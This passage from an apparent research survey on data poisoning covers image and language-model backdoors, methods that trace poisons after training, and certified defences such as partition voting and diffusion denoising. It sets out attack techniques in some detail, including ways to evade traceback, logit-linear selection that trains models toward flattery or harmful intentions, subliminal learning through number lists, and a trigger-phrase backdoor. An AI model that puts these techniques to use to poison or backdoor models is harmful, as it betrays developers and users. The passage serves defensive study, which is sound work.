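Most of the poisons that the traceback missed seem to have had little effect on the model. In a test with a physical trigger (a pair of glasses), Shan and colleagues removed only the missed poisons and reran the attack. Its success rate fell by 0.08 percentage points, compared with 1.02 points when they removed the same number of poisons at random. For the two clean-label image attacks, larger pixel changes made the poisons more effective and raised recall from 94.9% to 99.4%. Missing ineffective poisons does little harm to the repaired model, but an accomplice whose images were all ineffective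 could go unnoticed.

An investigator also needs to know whether poisoning caused the error. Models make ordinary mistakes, and an attacker can fool a clean model by altering its input at the time of use. In both cases, making the model forget either of the two clusters of training data should affect the wrong answer, so the program can't discard either cluster in the first round and stops. Shan and colleagues tested the program on 500 ordinary mistakes and 2,000 altered inputs, and it correctly attributed none of them to poisoning.

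The method isn't designed to trace poisoning that works by changing the order of genuine training images. Shumailov and colleagues poisoned a model this way, but the same images would have been harmless in a normal order, so there may be no group of poisoned images to find. Shan and colleagues exclude this attack because it requires access to the victim's training system.

### Attackers who expect an investigation

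Shan and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method. They assumed an attacker who could read all the training data, knew how the traceback worked, and could change each input value by up to 10%.

One countermeasure against tracing moved the poisons' gradients closer to those of clean images. For bullseye polytope on CIFAR-10, this lowered tracing precision only from 98.4% to 95.9%, while the attack's success rate fell from 86% to 9%. Moving the gradients even closer made the attack fail completely.

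Attackers can try to evade tracing by adding harmless "helper" images that fill the gap between the poisons and the clean data. Ten helpers cut the bullseye attack's success rate to 13%, and twenty cut it to zero. On a face-recognition backdoor, 10,000 helpers lowered the tracing precision from 99.8% to 94.1%, but the attack then succeeded only 21% of the time.

Splitting the poisons into two groups weakened the attack less. The face-recognition backdoor still worked at least 97% of the time, but the poisons didn't move far apart, and tracing precision and recall stayed at about 97% or higher. Using two triggers in one input didn't help the attacker either, because poisons with the same purpose ended up in the same cluster.

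These results are encouraging, but the method's designers chose which countermeasures to test, and filters have often looked strong until someone else attacked them. Shan and colleagues also describe a threat they didn't test, a "false flag", in which an attacker crafts a misclassification so that the traceback blames an innocent supplier. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) makes this more worrying because it presents an attack that manipulates the scores for each participant's contribution to a shared model without harming the model's accuracy. Shan and colleagues want a person to confirm any finding before a company acts on it.

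### Recording effects during training

A traceback done after training has to reconstruct how each image affected the model. Those effects can instead be recorded during training. *PoisonSpot* (Hailemariam and Eshete, 2025), a system designed for clean-label backdoors, does this by adapting dynamic taint tracking, a software security technique that marks untrusted input and follows it through a running program. It tracks what each training example contributes to parameter updates, then uses this history to estimate which examples had a poisoning effect and flags the riskiest for rejection.

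Ordinary training doesn't record how much each image contributed to an update, because it combines the gradients of a whole batch into one. A tracing system therefore has to separate out each image's share. The 18-layer network in many of the CIFAR-10 experiments has about 11 million parameters. Storing a full gradient for each of the 50,000 images would take about two terabytes per pass through the data, so a practical system has to store much less.

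The only independent figures at hand for PoisonSpot are poor. Yang and colleagues tested it against one newer attack on CIFAR-10, and it flagged 5% of the poisons and 73.84% of the clean images. Flagging images at random at the latter rate would have caught about 74% of the poisons. PoisonSpot's memory use peaked at over 100 gigabytes, and it needed a 5% sample of clean data. Yang and colleagues design attacks, and this single test doesn't show how PoisonSpot performs against the attacks it was built to detect. But it does show that a defense can use a detailed record of training and still flag the wrong images.

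*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data* also follows each example through training. Its system, TellTale, converts each example's trajectory into a frequency spectrum, where poisoned and clean examples differ in ways that aren't visible in the raw trajectory. TellTale needs no clean sample, and its detection accuracy was at least 95.52% in tests that included the Narcissus backdoor.

Few developers keep the records needed to trace poisoned examples. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) explains that tracing methods for federated learning, where many participants train on their own data and send in only the resulting updates, typically assume that someone stored the gradients. Developers of code-completion models don't keep them, so these methods don't work for those models. The paper also describes tracing as easier when a language model looks up documents before it answers, because an investigator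 can check the documents it retrieved.

### Why an investigator needs both kinds of record

Data provenance records where an example came from, while a training provenance record like PoisonSpot's covers how the example affected the model. A traceback like the one in *Poison Forensics* tries to work out that effect afterwards.

In the case of the misclassified airplane, the company's provenance records list a source for each of the 5,000 frog images. Every signature is valid and every hash matches, so the records give no reason to suspect one source more than another. A traceback might produce a list of 26 file numbers, but each file shows a correctly labelled frog, and without source records the company can't tell who sent it.

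The company looks up the 26 files and finds that 25 came from the vendor and one from a staff photographer. The vendor supplied only 10% of the frogs, so a random set of 26 would include two or three of its images. The photographer's image is probably a false positive. The 25 hashes still match the vendor's delivery, so nobody, including the company's own employees, altered those files after they arrived. This doesn't prove that the vendor altered them, since it may have bought the images already altered.

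Shan and colleagues say that a company can't assign responsibility unless it is confident that its source records are accurate and hard to tamper with.

### Noticing the error

Tracing can't start until someone notices the model misbehaving, and clean-label attacks are designed to make that unlikely. If a poisoned spam filter blocks one email from a competitor, the recipient may never know that the email existed. A backdoor might produce a single strange answer that looks like an ordinary mistake. By the time someone notices, the attacker may already have got what they wanted. Tracing also requires the company to have kept the exact input, the model and the full training set.

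Shan and colleagues argue that tracing could still deter attackers, because they have to escape every investigation while the investigator needs to succeed only once. The risk of being caught may worry a vendor with a contract and a reputation, but someone who bought a lapsed domain under a false name has much less to fear.

### Repairing the model

After a successful traceback, the company can close the route the attacker used, by dropping the vendor or securing a breached server. It also has to repair the model. The most thorough way is to delete the poisons and retrain from scratch, which takes little compute for a CIFAR-10 model but a lot for a large one. Unlearning instead tries to remove the influence of certain examples from the existing model. *Poison Forensics* uses a crude form of unlearning, meant only to test whether a cluster is benign. Methods with provable guarantees need more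 computation, and they quickly get worse as the number of examples to forget grows.

*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* cites work by Pawelczyk and colleagues showing that poisoning can persist through unlearning or retraining. This can happen when the traceback is incomplete. At 96.8% recall, for example, 16 of 500 poisons would remain in the training set, which could be enough for an attack like Checkerboard.

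It may therefore be safer to delete all 500 of the vendor's images, although this would remove a tenth of the frog images. The company could also use SAGE to search for more poisons like the ones it has found. It should then test the repaired model on the airplane photograph. A correct answer would show that this error is gone, but a traceback is only a search for the cause of the reported error, so an unrelated attack could still be in the data.

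## Can training be made to tolerate poison that nobody finds?

Screening and traceback can both miss poisons, but a company can also try to limit the damage from those that remain. Some methods come with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no attack below a certain size would change the model's answer for a given input. A certificate holds even if the attacker knows the defence, whereas several filters failed once attackers planned for them.

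### Splitting the data and taking a vote

The procedure that Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed has three steps:

1. Divide the training set into k parts, using the sum of each image's pixel values to decide where it goes.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Show a new input to all k models and answer with the class that gets the most votes.

The part an image goes into depends only on the image itself, so adding a poisoned image doesn't move any of the others. Levine and Feizi also sort the images in each part and fix the random numbers used in training, so a model whose part hasn't changed comes out exactly the same. One added poisoned image can therefore change at most one vote.

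Suppose 150 of 250 models classify a photograph as an airplane, 60 as a frog and 40 as something else. At worst, each poisoned part turns one airplane vote into a frog vote, which narrows the gap of 90 by two. After 44 such changes, "airplane" still leads by 106 votes to 104. A 45th would produce a tie, which a fixed rule settles. So poisoning up to 44 parts can't change the answer.

The company doesn't have to know whether its data is clean. If the training set contains at most 44 poisons, the models would give the same answer without them, though that answer may still be wrong. The certificate applies whatever the poisons contain, including altered frog photographs, wrong labels and genuine photographs that an attacker selected. It also covers removed images as well as added ones.

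Altering an image already in the dataset counts as two changes, because the original disappears from one part and the altered version may land in another. A certificate of 44 therefore covers the frog vendor adding 25 altered images, but not an employee altering 25 existing ones, which counts as 50 changes.

### What the vote costs

Each model learns from only a small part of the data, so accuracy falls. The last column of the table shows how many training examples can be added or removed with at least half of the test images still certain to be classified correctly.

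| Training set | Models | Accuracy (%) | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9 | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 50 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5 | – |
| GTSRB, 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.2 | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.9 | 4 |

An ordinary network trained on all of CIFAR-10 classifies more than 90% of test images correctly. When the training data is split among 250 models, each learns from about 200 images and alone classifies only 35% correctly. The certificate cannot exceed half the number of models, so a large certificate needs many models. But when each model has too little data, the votes spread across more classes and the gaps between their vote counts shrink. The digit collection tolerates much more poison because a model can learn digits from a few dozen examples.

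Nine changes are 0.018% of CIFAR-10, fewer than the 20 images Checkerboard used. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) report in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* that 250 models could guarantee the right answer against 20 changes on 34% of test images, and 50 models could do so on 19%. The vendor's 25 poisons would lower the figure for 250 models to around 30%.

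Guarantees are much stronger when the attacker can change only labels. In Levine and Feizi's version for that case, every model learns from all the images without their labels, and only the labels are divided among the models. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models were 89% accurate and, for half of the test images, tolerated 392 changed training labels. The guarantee doesn't help against a clean-label attacker, who alters the images that every model learns from. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) also covers only changed labels.

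### Giving each image to several models

Wang and colleagues' finite aggregation method gets a larger certificate from the same data by cutting the training set into smaller pieces and giving each piece to several models. One CIFAR-10 test used 1,600 pieces and 1,600 models, and each model trained on 32 pieces. That is still a fiftieth of the data, so accuracy stayed at about 70%.

A poison now reaches 32 of the 1,600 models, the same share as one in 50. The gain comes from measuring the possible damage more precisely. The original certificate has to assume that every poison takes a vote from the leader and gives it to the runner-up. With finite aggregation, the software can check how the models that share a piece currently vote. Suppose "airplane" leads, "frog" is the runner-up, and four models share a piece. Two of them vote "airplane", one "frog" and one "ship". A poison in that piece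 could at worst turn all four into frog votes. This would narrow the gap by two for each airplane vote, one for the ship vote and nothing for the frog vote. The total is five, instead of the eight that the original certificate would assume.

The improvement was modest, and the company would have to train and run 32 times as many models to get it. With ten changes to CIFAR-10, the share of test images with a guaranteed right answer rose from 46.4% to 50.3%. The largest gain on any of the three collections was 4.8 percentage points. *Run-Off Election* (2023) improves the certificates of both methods by adding a second round of voting.

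Better voting rules may not add much more. If the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, both partition methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the models learn from as little data as the task allows. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) showed in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* that such certificates can fail when the attacker's share of the data stays fixed as the dataset grows.

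### One vote per source

Dividing the images by pixel values spreads each supplier's images over many models. If all 500 of the frog vendor's images were poisoned, they would reach about 216 of the 250 parts, far too many for the vote to withstand. If the company put all of the vendor's images in the same part, the vendor could change only one vote, however many images it poisoned. The certificate would then be based on the number of dishonest suppliers instead of the number of poisoned images. The company could use source records directly in training this way, even when nothing in them looks wrong.

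Researchers have tested versions of this idea. *FLCert* (2022) applies it to federated learning. It divides the participants into groups, trains one model per group and takes a majority vote, so a limited number of malicious participants provably can't change the answer. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) divides the data by date, trains one model for each month and takes a vote among the latest 24.

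Suppose an attack on such a system began no more than eight months ago. The latest eight models may all be poisoned, but the other 16 can't be. If 13 of those 16 choose one category and three choose another, the eight suspect models can raise the second category to at most 11 votes, so the answer stays the same however many examples the attacker added.

The test used 191,939 news headlines in 41 categories, published between 2012 and 2017. For a sizeable share of the test headlines, the guarantee covered attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Splitting the data by month reduced accuracy only slightly, but news is an unusually favourable case. A model trained on only the latest month was right 54.1% of the time, slightly more often than one trained on the latest year. Photographs of frogs don't go out of date as news does, so a monthly split would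 probably reduce accuracy more for them.

The guarantee also assumes that attackers can't set the dates. If the company dates each image by when the dataset's maintainers listed it, someone who buys a lapsed domain could swap in a new poisoned image that would get an old date. Dating images by when the company downloaded them would avoid this problem.

No published test appears to use commercial suppliers or websites as the sources, so the benefit to a company like the one in the example is an inference. A model trained only on the vendor's images would have no examples of airplanes, so the company would have to combine several suppliers' data in each part, and it would need hundreds of suppliers to fill hundreds of parts. It would also need a reliable way to identify suppliers, since an attacker with ten company names could control ten votes. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) also recommends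 keeping each source's data separate, but its method combines the sources' gradients during training instead of the votes of finished models.

### How far the guarantees scale

The largest test of partition voting appears to be in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023), which used 1.28 million ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. A single network trained on all of them classified 52.5% of test images correctly, compared with 35.9% for three models voting together and 18.3% for 16. With 16 models, the certificate can't cover more than eight poisoned images, or about 0.0006% of the training set.

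Training all 16 models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single network, because each model had less to learn and could use a narrower network. But classifying the test images took six to eight times as long.

Voting also gave some protection beyond the certificate, since one poisoned example is often not enough to change a model's vote. In a dirty-label backdoor test with 32 poisoned images, voting among 16 models reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 23%. With 128 poisoned images, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

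Partition voting works better when the models already have most of the abilities they need. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of a language model calling outside software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a small, already trained language model on each part. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the tool call that the copies chose by vote. The copies chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning.

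This guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. Poison in the data used to train the original model would affect all 500 copies. Running the copies one after another on a single GPU raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds, though a company with enough hardware could run them in parallel.

Other kinds of data remain difficult to protect. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies models that learn from networks of linked items. When it divided the links among more than about 30 models, their combined accuracy fell below that of a model that ignores links. The paper's own method recovers much of the accuracy, but in one case it gives hardly any usable guarantee against even a single poisoned label or link.

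A certificate therefore exists for more than a million images, but the model is too inaccurate and the certificate too small to be much use. The largest datasets with a meaningful guarantee against a given number of poisons seem to be the 60,000 MNIST digits and the 50,000 tool-calling examples. The headline collection is larger, but each vote used only 24 months of it, about 65,000 headlines. Its guarantee also assumes a limit on when an attack happens, not on how many poisons it uses.

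### Cleaning every image

Another approach is to clean the whole training set without working out which images are poisoned. In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) add random noise to every image, then remove it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into natural pictures. The noise drowns out the attacker's faint changes, and nothing in the diffusion model's training would lead it to restore them.

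To get a certificate, a defender repeats this with fresh noise, trains a model on each cleaned copy of the dataset and takes a vote. If σ is the strength of the noise and p is a cautious estimate of the share of models that choose the leading class, the answer is very likely to stay the same as long as the attacker's changes to the training images total less than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The limit is about 0.32 when σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9. Changing every pixel of one CIFAR-10 image by 16 out of 255, the maximum in most of the paper's tests, produces a change of size 3.48. The certificate in this example therefore doesn't cover even one such poison, and the attackers had up to 500.

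The measured results are much better than the guarantee. Hong and colleagues tested seven clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 and report success rates of 0% to 16% after cleaning. On a fine-tuned network, weak noise (σ = 0.1) cut the success rate of bullseye polytope from 100% to zero and left accuracy almost unchanged. Networks trained from scratch lost more accuracy. Gradient matching's success rate fell from 65% to 9%, but accuracy fell from 92.3% to 86.5%. Stronger noise (σ = 0.25) reduced the success rate to 3% and accuracy to 72%. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet raised that accuracy to 79%, and the attack then never succeeded.

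Some of the paper's results fall outside the 0–16% range. When the attacker was limited in the total change to each image rather than the change to each pixel, gradient matching still succeeded 54% of the time after cleaning with weak noise. The success rate of Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor for networks trained from scratch, rose from 40.5% to 66.5%. Stronger noise reduced these rates to 10% and 19.5%. Two of the seven attacks, Turner's backdoor and hidden trigger, worked no more than 7% of the time without a defence, so they barely tested the method.

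The certificate doesn't cover backdoors, because the attacker also changes the input when the model is in use. It doesn't cover selection-only poisoning either. If the vendor delivers 500 genuine frog photographs chosen to mislead the model, there is no tampering to remove, and the cleaned photographs would probably be just as misleading. Partition voting covers such images, but only when there are few of them.

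Hong and colleagues also didn't test poisons designed to survive the cleaning, and they suggest that current attacks don't make full use of the changes available to them. Such poisons might work better, since a coarser Checkerboard pattern recovered much of the success that blurring had removed.

### Changing how the model trains

Robust training methods leave the dataset alone and make the model less sensitive to small changes in it. Hong and colleagues compared three of them with denoising and run-off election:

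- DP-SGD, a method from privacy research, limits how much each image can contribute to a parameter update and adds random noise to the update.
- Adversarial training alters images during training to make them as hard as possible for the network to classify.
- Friendly noise adds noise that the defender has chosen to disturb the network's answers as little as possible, together with some weak random noise.

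The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 in percent, with the model's accuracy in brackets. Bullseye polytope attacked a fine-tuned network, and the other two attacked networks trained from scratch.

| Defence | Bullseye polytope | Gradient matching | Sleeper Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 (93.5) | 65 (92.3) | 35 (92.4) |
| Diffusion denoising | 0 (93.5) | 9 (86.5) | 17 (86.0) |
| DP-SGD | 7 (93.9) | 4 (76.0) | 5 (74.8) |
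| Adversarial training | 96 (90.3) | 2 (66.5) | 6 (69.0) |
| Friendly noise | 10 (90.2) | 8 (87.6) | 14 (87.4) |
| Run-off election | – | 10 (70.2) | 12 (68.6) |

For networks trained from scratch, DP-SGD and adversarial training reduced the attack success rate to 6% or less, but the model misclassified about a quarter to a third of ordinary images. Friendly noise and denoising kept accuracy above 85%, but more attacks succeeded. Run-off election lowered accuracy about as much as adversarial training and stopped fewer attacks. Adversarial training did almost nothing against bullseye polytope. Hong and colleagues suspect that those poisons already resemble the hard examples that adversarial training creates, so the training may have changed them very little.

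Of the three robust training methods, only DP-SGD has a certificate, and on CIFAR-10 it covers an attacker who changes a single image. The other two might do worse against an attacker who prepares for them.

Attackers can adapt to data augmentation. Geiping and colleagues recovered most of their attack's success by augmenting the images while making the poisons. Developers who already augment their images still get some protection against attackers who haven't prepared for it. Hong and colleagues didn't include stronger augmentation in their comparison.

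Common ways of stopping a network from memorising its training data don't seem to help either. Gao and colleagues tried dropout, which randomly hides parts of the input during training, and L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, but neither protected the models against targeted poisoning. More accurate types of model, such as the convolutional networks widely used for images, tended to be easier to attack, possibly because they fit individual training examples more closely.

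## Does the problem arise when language models learn from text that is accurate and harmless?

Training text for a language model usually has no class labels, so the closest equivalent of a label audit is to read each response and check whether it is accurate and harmless. Many developers also train on preference data, in which each example is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better. For these examples, a reviewer also checks whether the marked answer is better. Like a label audit, these checks look at one example at a time, so an attacker can choose examples that pass them and still change what the model learns.

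### Choosing from an ordinary dataset

The clearest case is logit-linear selection, the method Aden-Ali and colleagues used to get Spanish answers from a model trained on text without any Spanish. It is a form of selection-only poisoning. The attacker writes the desired behaviour as an instruction, such as "answer everything in Spanish". An existing language model, the selector, then gives every pair of answers in the dataset a score:

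w = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

Here p is the prompt, r⁺ the better answer, r⁻ the worse one and s the instruction. P is the probability that the selector assigns to an answer. The first bracket measures how strongly the selector favours the better answer with the instruction, and the second measures this without it. The score is how much the instruction raises that preference.

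Suppose the two answers have log-probabilities of −40 and −42 without the instruction, and −45 and −48 with it. The gap grows from 2 to 3, so the score is 1. The instruction has therefore multiplied the odds in favour of the better answer by about 2.7. Both answers became less likely, as expected, since they are in English and the instruction is to use Spanish, but the worse one's probability fell by a larger factor. The method adjusts the scores for answer length and keeps the highest-scoring pairs. Another model, the student, then trains on those pairs without ever receiving the instruction.

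Shetty (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, describes the main experiments. The dataset was Tulu 2.5, a public collection for training helpful assistants, and the selector was a version of the open model OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters. The researchers kept the top-scoring tenth of the pairs and removed any that were directly related to the instruction. They tested three kinds of behaviour:

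- Mentioning a favourite animal. No training pair mentioned the animal, and the test was how often it came up in answers to ten general-knowledge prompts, with 100 answers to each. One student, asked about budgeting, warned of "the elephant in the bushes".
- Answering in another language, after training only on English text.
- Acting like a ruler who wants to subordinate humanity, as judged by another AI model.

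All three kinds of behaviour appeared in students that had no instruction to produce them. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) repeated the method with a smaller selector, choosing 25,000 of 740,000 pairs to make models either flatter their users or express harmful intentions. For comparison, they also trained each model on 25,000 random pairs. Models trained on the selected pairs showed more of the intended trait than both the untrained student and the models trained on random pairs, so ordinary preference training doesn't explain the effect.

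Hu and colleagues altered the data in these experiments by cutting every answer to its first 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) before scoring it, so a reviewer would have been judging fragments. They cut every pair the same way, though, and the cut had nothing to do with the intended behaviour. A more important limit is that each student trained only on selected pairs, a poison rate of 100%. This represents an attacker who supplies a company's entire preference dataset, and one who supplied only a tenth of it would probably have much less effect.

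A selected answer can look unrelated to the instruction and still be inaccurate. A large preference dataset contains ordinary mistakes, and a careful reviewer would reject some of the pairs. But the score doesn't depend on those mistakes, so removing them would probably leave most of the effect in place.

### Why weak effects add up

Most selected pairs have only a slight connection with the instruction. Aden-Ali and colleagues explain the pairs' combined effect by assuming that a language model's log-probabilities can be approximated from two lists of numbers. One list, ψ(p, r), depends on the prompt and answer, and the other, φ(s), depends on the instruction. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives approximately log P(r | p, s), the log-probability of the answer given the prompt and instruction. Lists of about 10,000 numbers seem to be long enough for a good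 approximation.

Under this assumption, an instruction s pushes the model in a fixed direction, v = φ(s) − φ(no instruction). The score of a pair is then roughly how far ψ(p, r⁺) − ψ(p, r⁻) points along v.

Suppose the lists have only two entries and v is (1, 0). Each selected pair contributes either (0.1, 1) or (0.1, −1), with equal probability. Any one pair points nearly at right angles to v, and a reviewer would see only what the second entry represents, such as a more polite or shorter answer. Over 10,000 pairs, the first entries add up to 1,000, while the second entries mostly cancel, typically leaving about 100, positive or negative. The total therefore points almost exactly along v. Gradient matching relies on the same arithmetic for images.

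This cancelling also explains why preference data suits the method. In a dataset with one answer per prompt, the answers tend to push the model in the same direction, towards whatever the dataset was built to teach, and this can mask a weak common component. Differences between two answers point in more varied directions, so they cancel more.

Shetty also states a theorem for a student that starts out similar to the selector. If the assumed structure and some milder conditions hold, and the student fits the selected pairs well, its preferences will shift in a way that correlates with the shift the instruction would have caused. The theorem doesn't predict how often the student will answer in Spanish. Stanford's seminar slides on this work, *Subliminal Effects* (2026), list as an open question whether the structure explains the effects.

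If different models have similar lists ψ, pairs chosen with one model should also work on another. Aden-Ali and colleagues report that the effects do persist across models with different architectures. In the replication, pairs chosen with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 changed four unrelated students, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, though all four are small by current standards. This transfer gives an attacker a considerable advantage, because many of the image attacks became much weaker on a network the attacker didn't know.

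### Lists of numbers that pass on a preference

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that even lists of numbers can change a model's preferences, an effect they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a teacher model to love owls and then had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They used software to discard any output that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers. A student model trained on the remaining lists became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. A reviewer would have no reason to reject a list such as 482, 971, 675, because it is neither inaccurate nor harmful.

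The original experiments suggested that the teacher and student have to start from the same model. According to Stanford, numbers generated by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on the same model, but not one based on Qwen 2.5. Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting parameters toward the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

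Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared start helps a lot but isn't necessary. They used small open models whose developers had released several versions, trained from different random parameters or on the same data in a different order. For each kind of teacher-student pairing, they counted the training runs in which the student gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than any control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from a model with no implanted preference.

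| Teacher and student | Runs above every control (%) | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14 | 2.5 |

Even the lowest of these shares was well above chance. But the typical effect between unrelated models was tiny. One run with different starting parameters and data order did gain 61 points.

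Tang and colleagues also tested where in the data the signal is. They took number lists from a model without the preference and replaced every number with a random draw that matched only how often the biased teacher used each number. Students still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect in the Pythia family of models and 5% to 36% in the OLMo family. Since each number was drawn independently, the preference was in the frequencies across the whole dataset, and no single list could contain a message for a reviewer to find.

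The effect also varies between models for reasons that researchers don't fully understand. When Hu and colleagues trained four models on 10,000 number lists each, two Llama models hardly changed. Those two changed much more when the researchers added 16 random tokens to their system prompts, or trained only the part of the network that turns tokens into numbers. So a company that trains one model on a dataset and sees no change can't conclude that the data is safe when training is done differently.

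Subliminal effects can occur with ordinary text as well as numbers. Tang and colleagues cite 2026 work by Draganov and others in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text that had been filtered, so removing suspicious examples one at a time can fail.

### Bird names from another century

In these cases somebody deliberately gave a model a trait or chose data to produce one, but a dataset can also have an unintended effect that its makers overlook. Betley and colleagues (2025) use the term "weird generalization" for one form of this, in which a model learns facts about a narrow subject and changes its behaviour on unrelated ones. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers fine-tuned a model on bird names, at first not noticing that the names were archaic. The model then behaved as if it were in the nineteenth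 century.

This case is less clear-cut than the number lists, because a sufficiently expert auditor could have caught the cause. An ornithologist would have recognised the old names and might have called them outdated. But the auditor would have had to check what the names had in common, not just whether each one belonged to a bird.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

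The backdoor didn't work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

A reviewer would have rejected these documents, because each consisted of ordinary text followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but those examples contained openly harmful answers. The study shows how few bad documents an attacker needs, but leaves open whether 250 accurate and harmless ones could have a similar effect. Anthropic, which took part in the research, limits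 the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

Whether the number of poisons stays constant may also depend on the trigger. A made-up phrase appears nowhere else in the training text, so the model doesn't learn a competing response to it from extra clean text. Nightshade targeted common subjects such as dogs, and the number of poisons it needed grew in proportion to the number of clean images of the subject. Logit-linear selection changes how a model answers in general, so in this respect it is probably closer to Nightshade than to the gibberish backdoor. Consistent with this, Hu and colleagues found that the student's preference weakened as they replaced more of the biased number lists with unbiased ones.

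### Turning a dataset back into an instruction

If the trait is in the dataset as a whole, a defender needs a test that examines the whole dataset. Hu and colleagues propose one called SALVE, which looks for the instruction that best explains the data. Suppose a teacher wrote the answers while following an instruction s\*. For any other instruction s, the average error in predicting those answers is

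error(s) = error(s\*) + D(s\*, s)

where D measures how differently the model answers under the two instructions and is never negative. The original instruction therefore has the lowest possible error, at least with unlimited, unfiltered data from the same model. Trying every possible instruction is out of the question, so SALVE takes a shortcut:

1. Put 128 adjustable lists of numbers where the model's instructions normally go. Leave the model itself unchanged, and adjust the lists until it predicts the dataset as well as possible.
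2. Ask the model to repeat its instructions, which turns the lists into sentences.
3. Build the description one sentence at a time. In each round, generate 64 possible continuations, measure how well each version predicts 256 training examples, and keep the best four.

Hu and colleagues ran SALVE five times on each of four sets of number lists, which came from teacher models that favoured cats, dogs, eagles or owls. In 18 of the 20 runs, the recovered text named the right animal. When they gave these texts to a model as instructions, it named that animal 88% of the time on average, compared with 4% with no instruction. An older method that also turns learned lists into words succeeded in 17 of 20 runs, and seven other methods never succeeded. Each SALVE run took about an hour and a half on one data-centre GPU. SALVE also found the animal in data that had hardly changed the Llama students,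 so it can reveal a problem that a trial training run would miss.

Data from logit-linear selection was harder to diagnose. Hu and colleagues ran SALVE three times on each of five models, and an AI auditor read each recovered text and predicted how training would change the model. For the data that taught flattery, every model had at least one run where the auditor was right in at least 80% of its attempts, but in five of the 15 runs it was right in 10% or less. One of those five produced an instruction to make mean remarks, which is nearly the opposite of flattery. For the data that taught harmful intentions, almost every model had at least one run that scored well. Random preference data nearly always produced generic text that didn't point to either trait.

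SALVE did worst when the teacher's preference came from directly adjusting its internal activity instead of from an instruction, naming the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36 runs, the search found a text that named the animal but selected one that predicted the data better.

A company would therefore have to run SALVE several times and treat the results as leads to investigate. The recovered texts contain invented details, such as strong opinions about carbohydrates, and a single instruction may describe only the strongest effect in a dataset. Hu and colleagues also tested only datasets built to have a hidden effect, so their results don't show how often SALVE would flag accidental quirks in ordinary data.

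### Learning only what several sources agree on

Narang and colleagues try to remove hidden effects without identifying them. They assume that a company buys several datasets for the same task, which all teach the skill it wants but have different side effects. Their method trains one teacher model on each dataset. The teachers then jointly write new answers to all the prompts, and a fresh copy of the original model trains on those answers.

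The teachers write one token at a time. Under the simplest rule, each possible token gets the lowest probability that any teacher gives it. If the prompt asks for a favourite animal and one teacher gives "panda" a probability of 0.30 while another gives it 0.02, the rule uses 0.02, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. A more cautious rule starts from the original model's probabilities and changes a token's probability only if every teacher moved it in the same direction. It then applies the smallest of the teachers' changes.

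In one test, two datasets each taught a model to end its answers with a joke. One also contained number lists from a model that favored pandas, and the other contained lists from a model that favored eagles. The final student model ended 86% of its answers with a joke, while its preference for the two animals rose by a total of only 0.55 percentage points.

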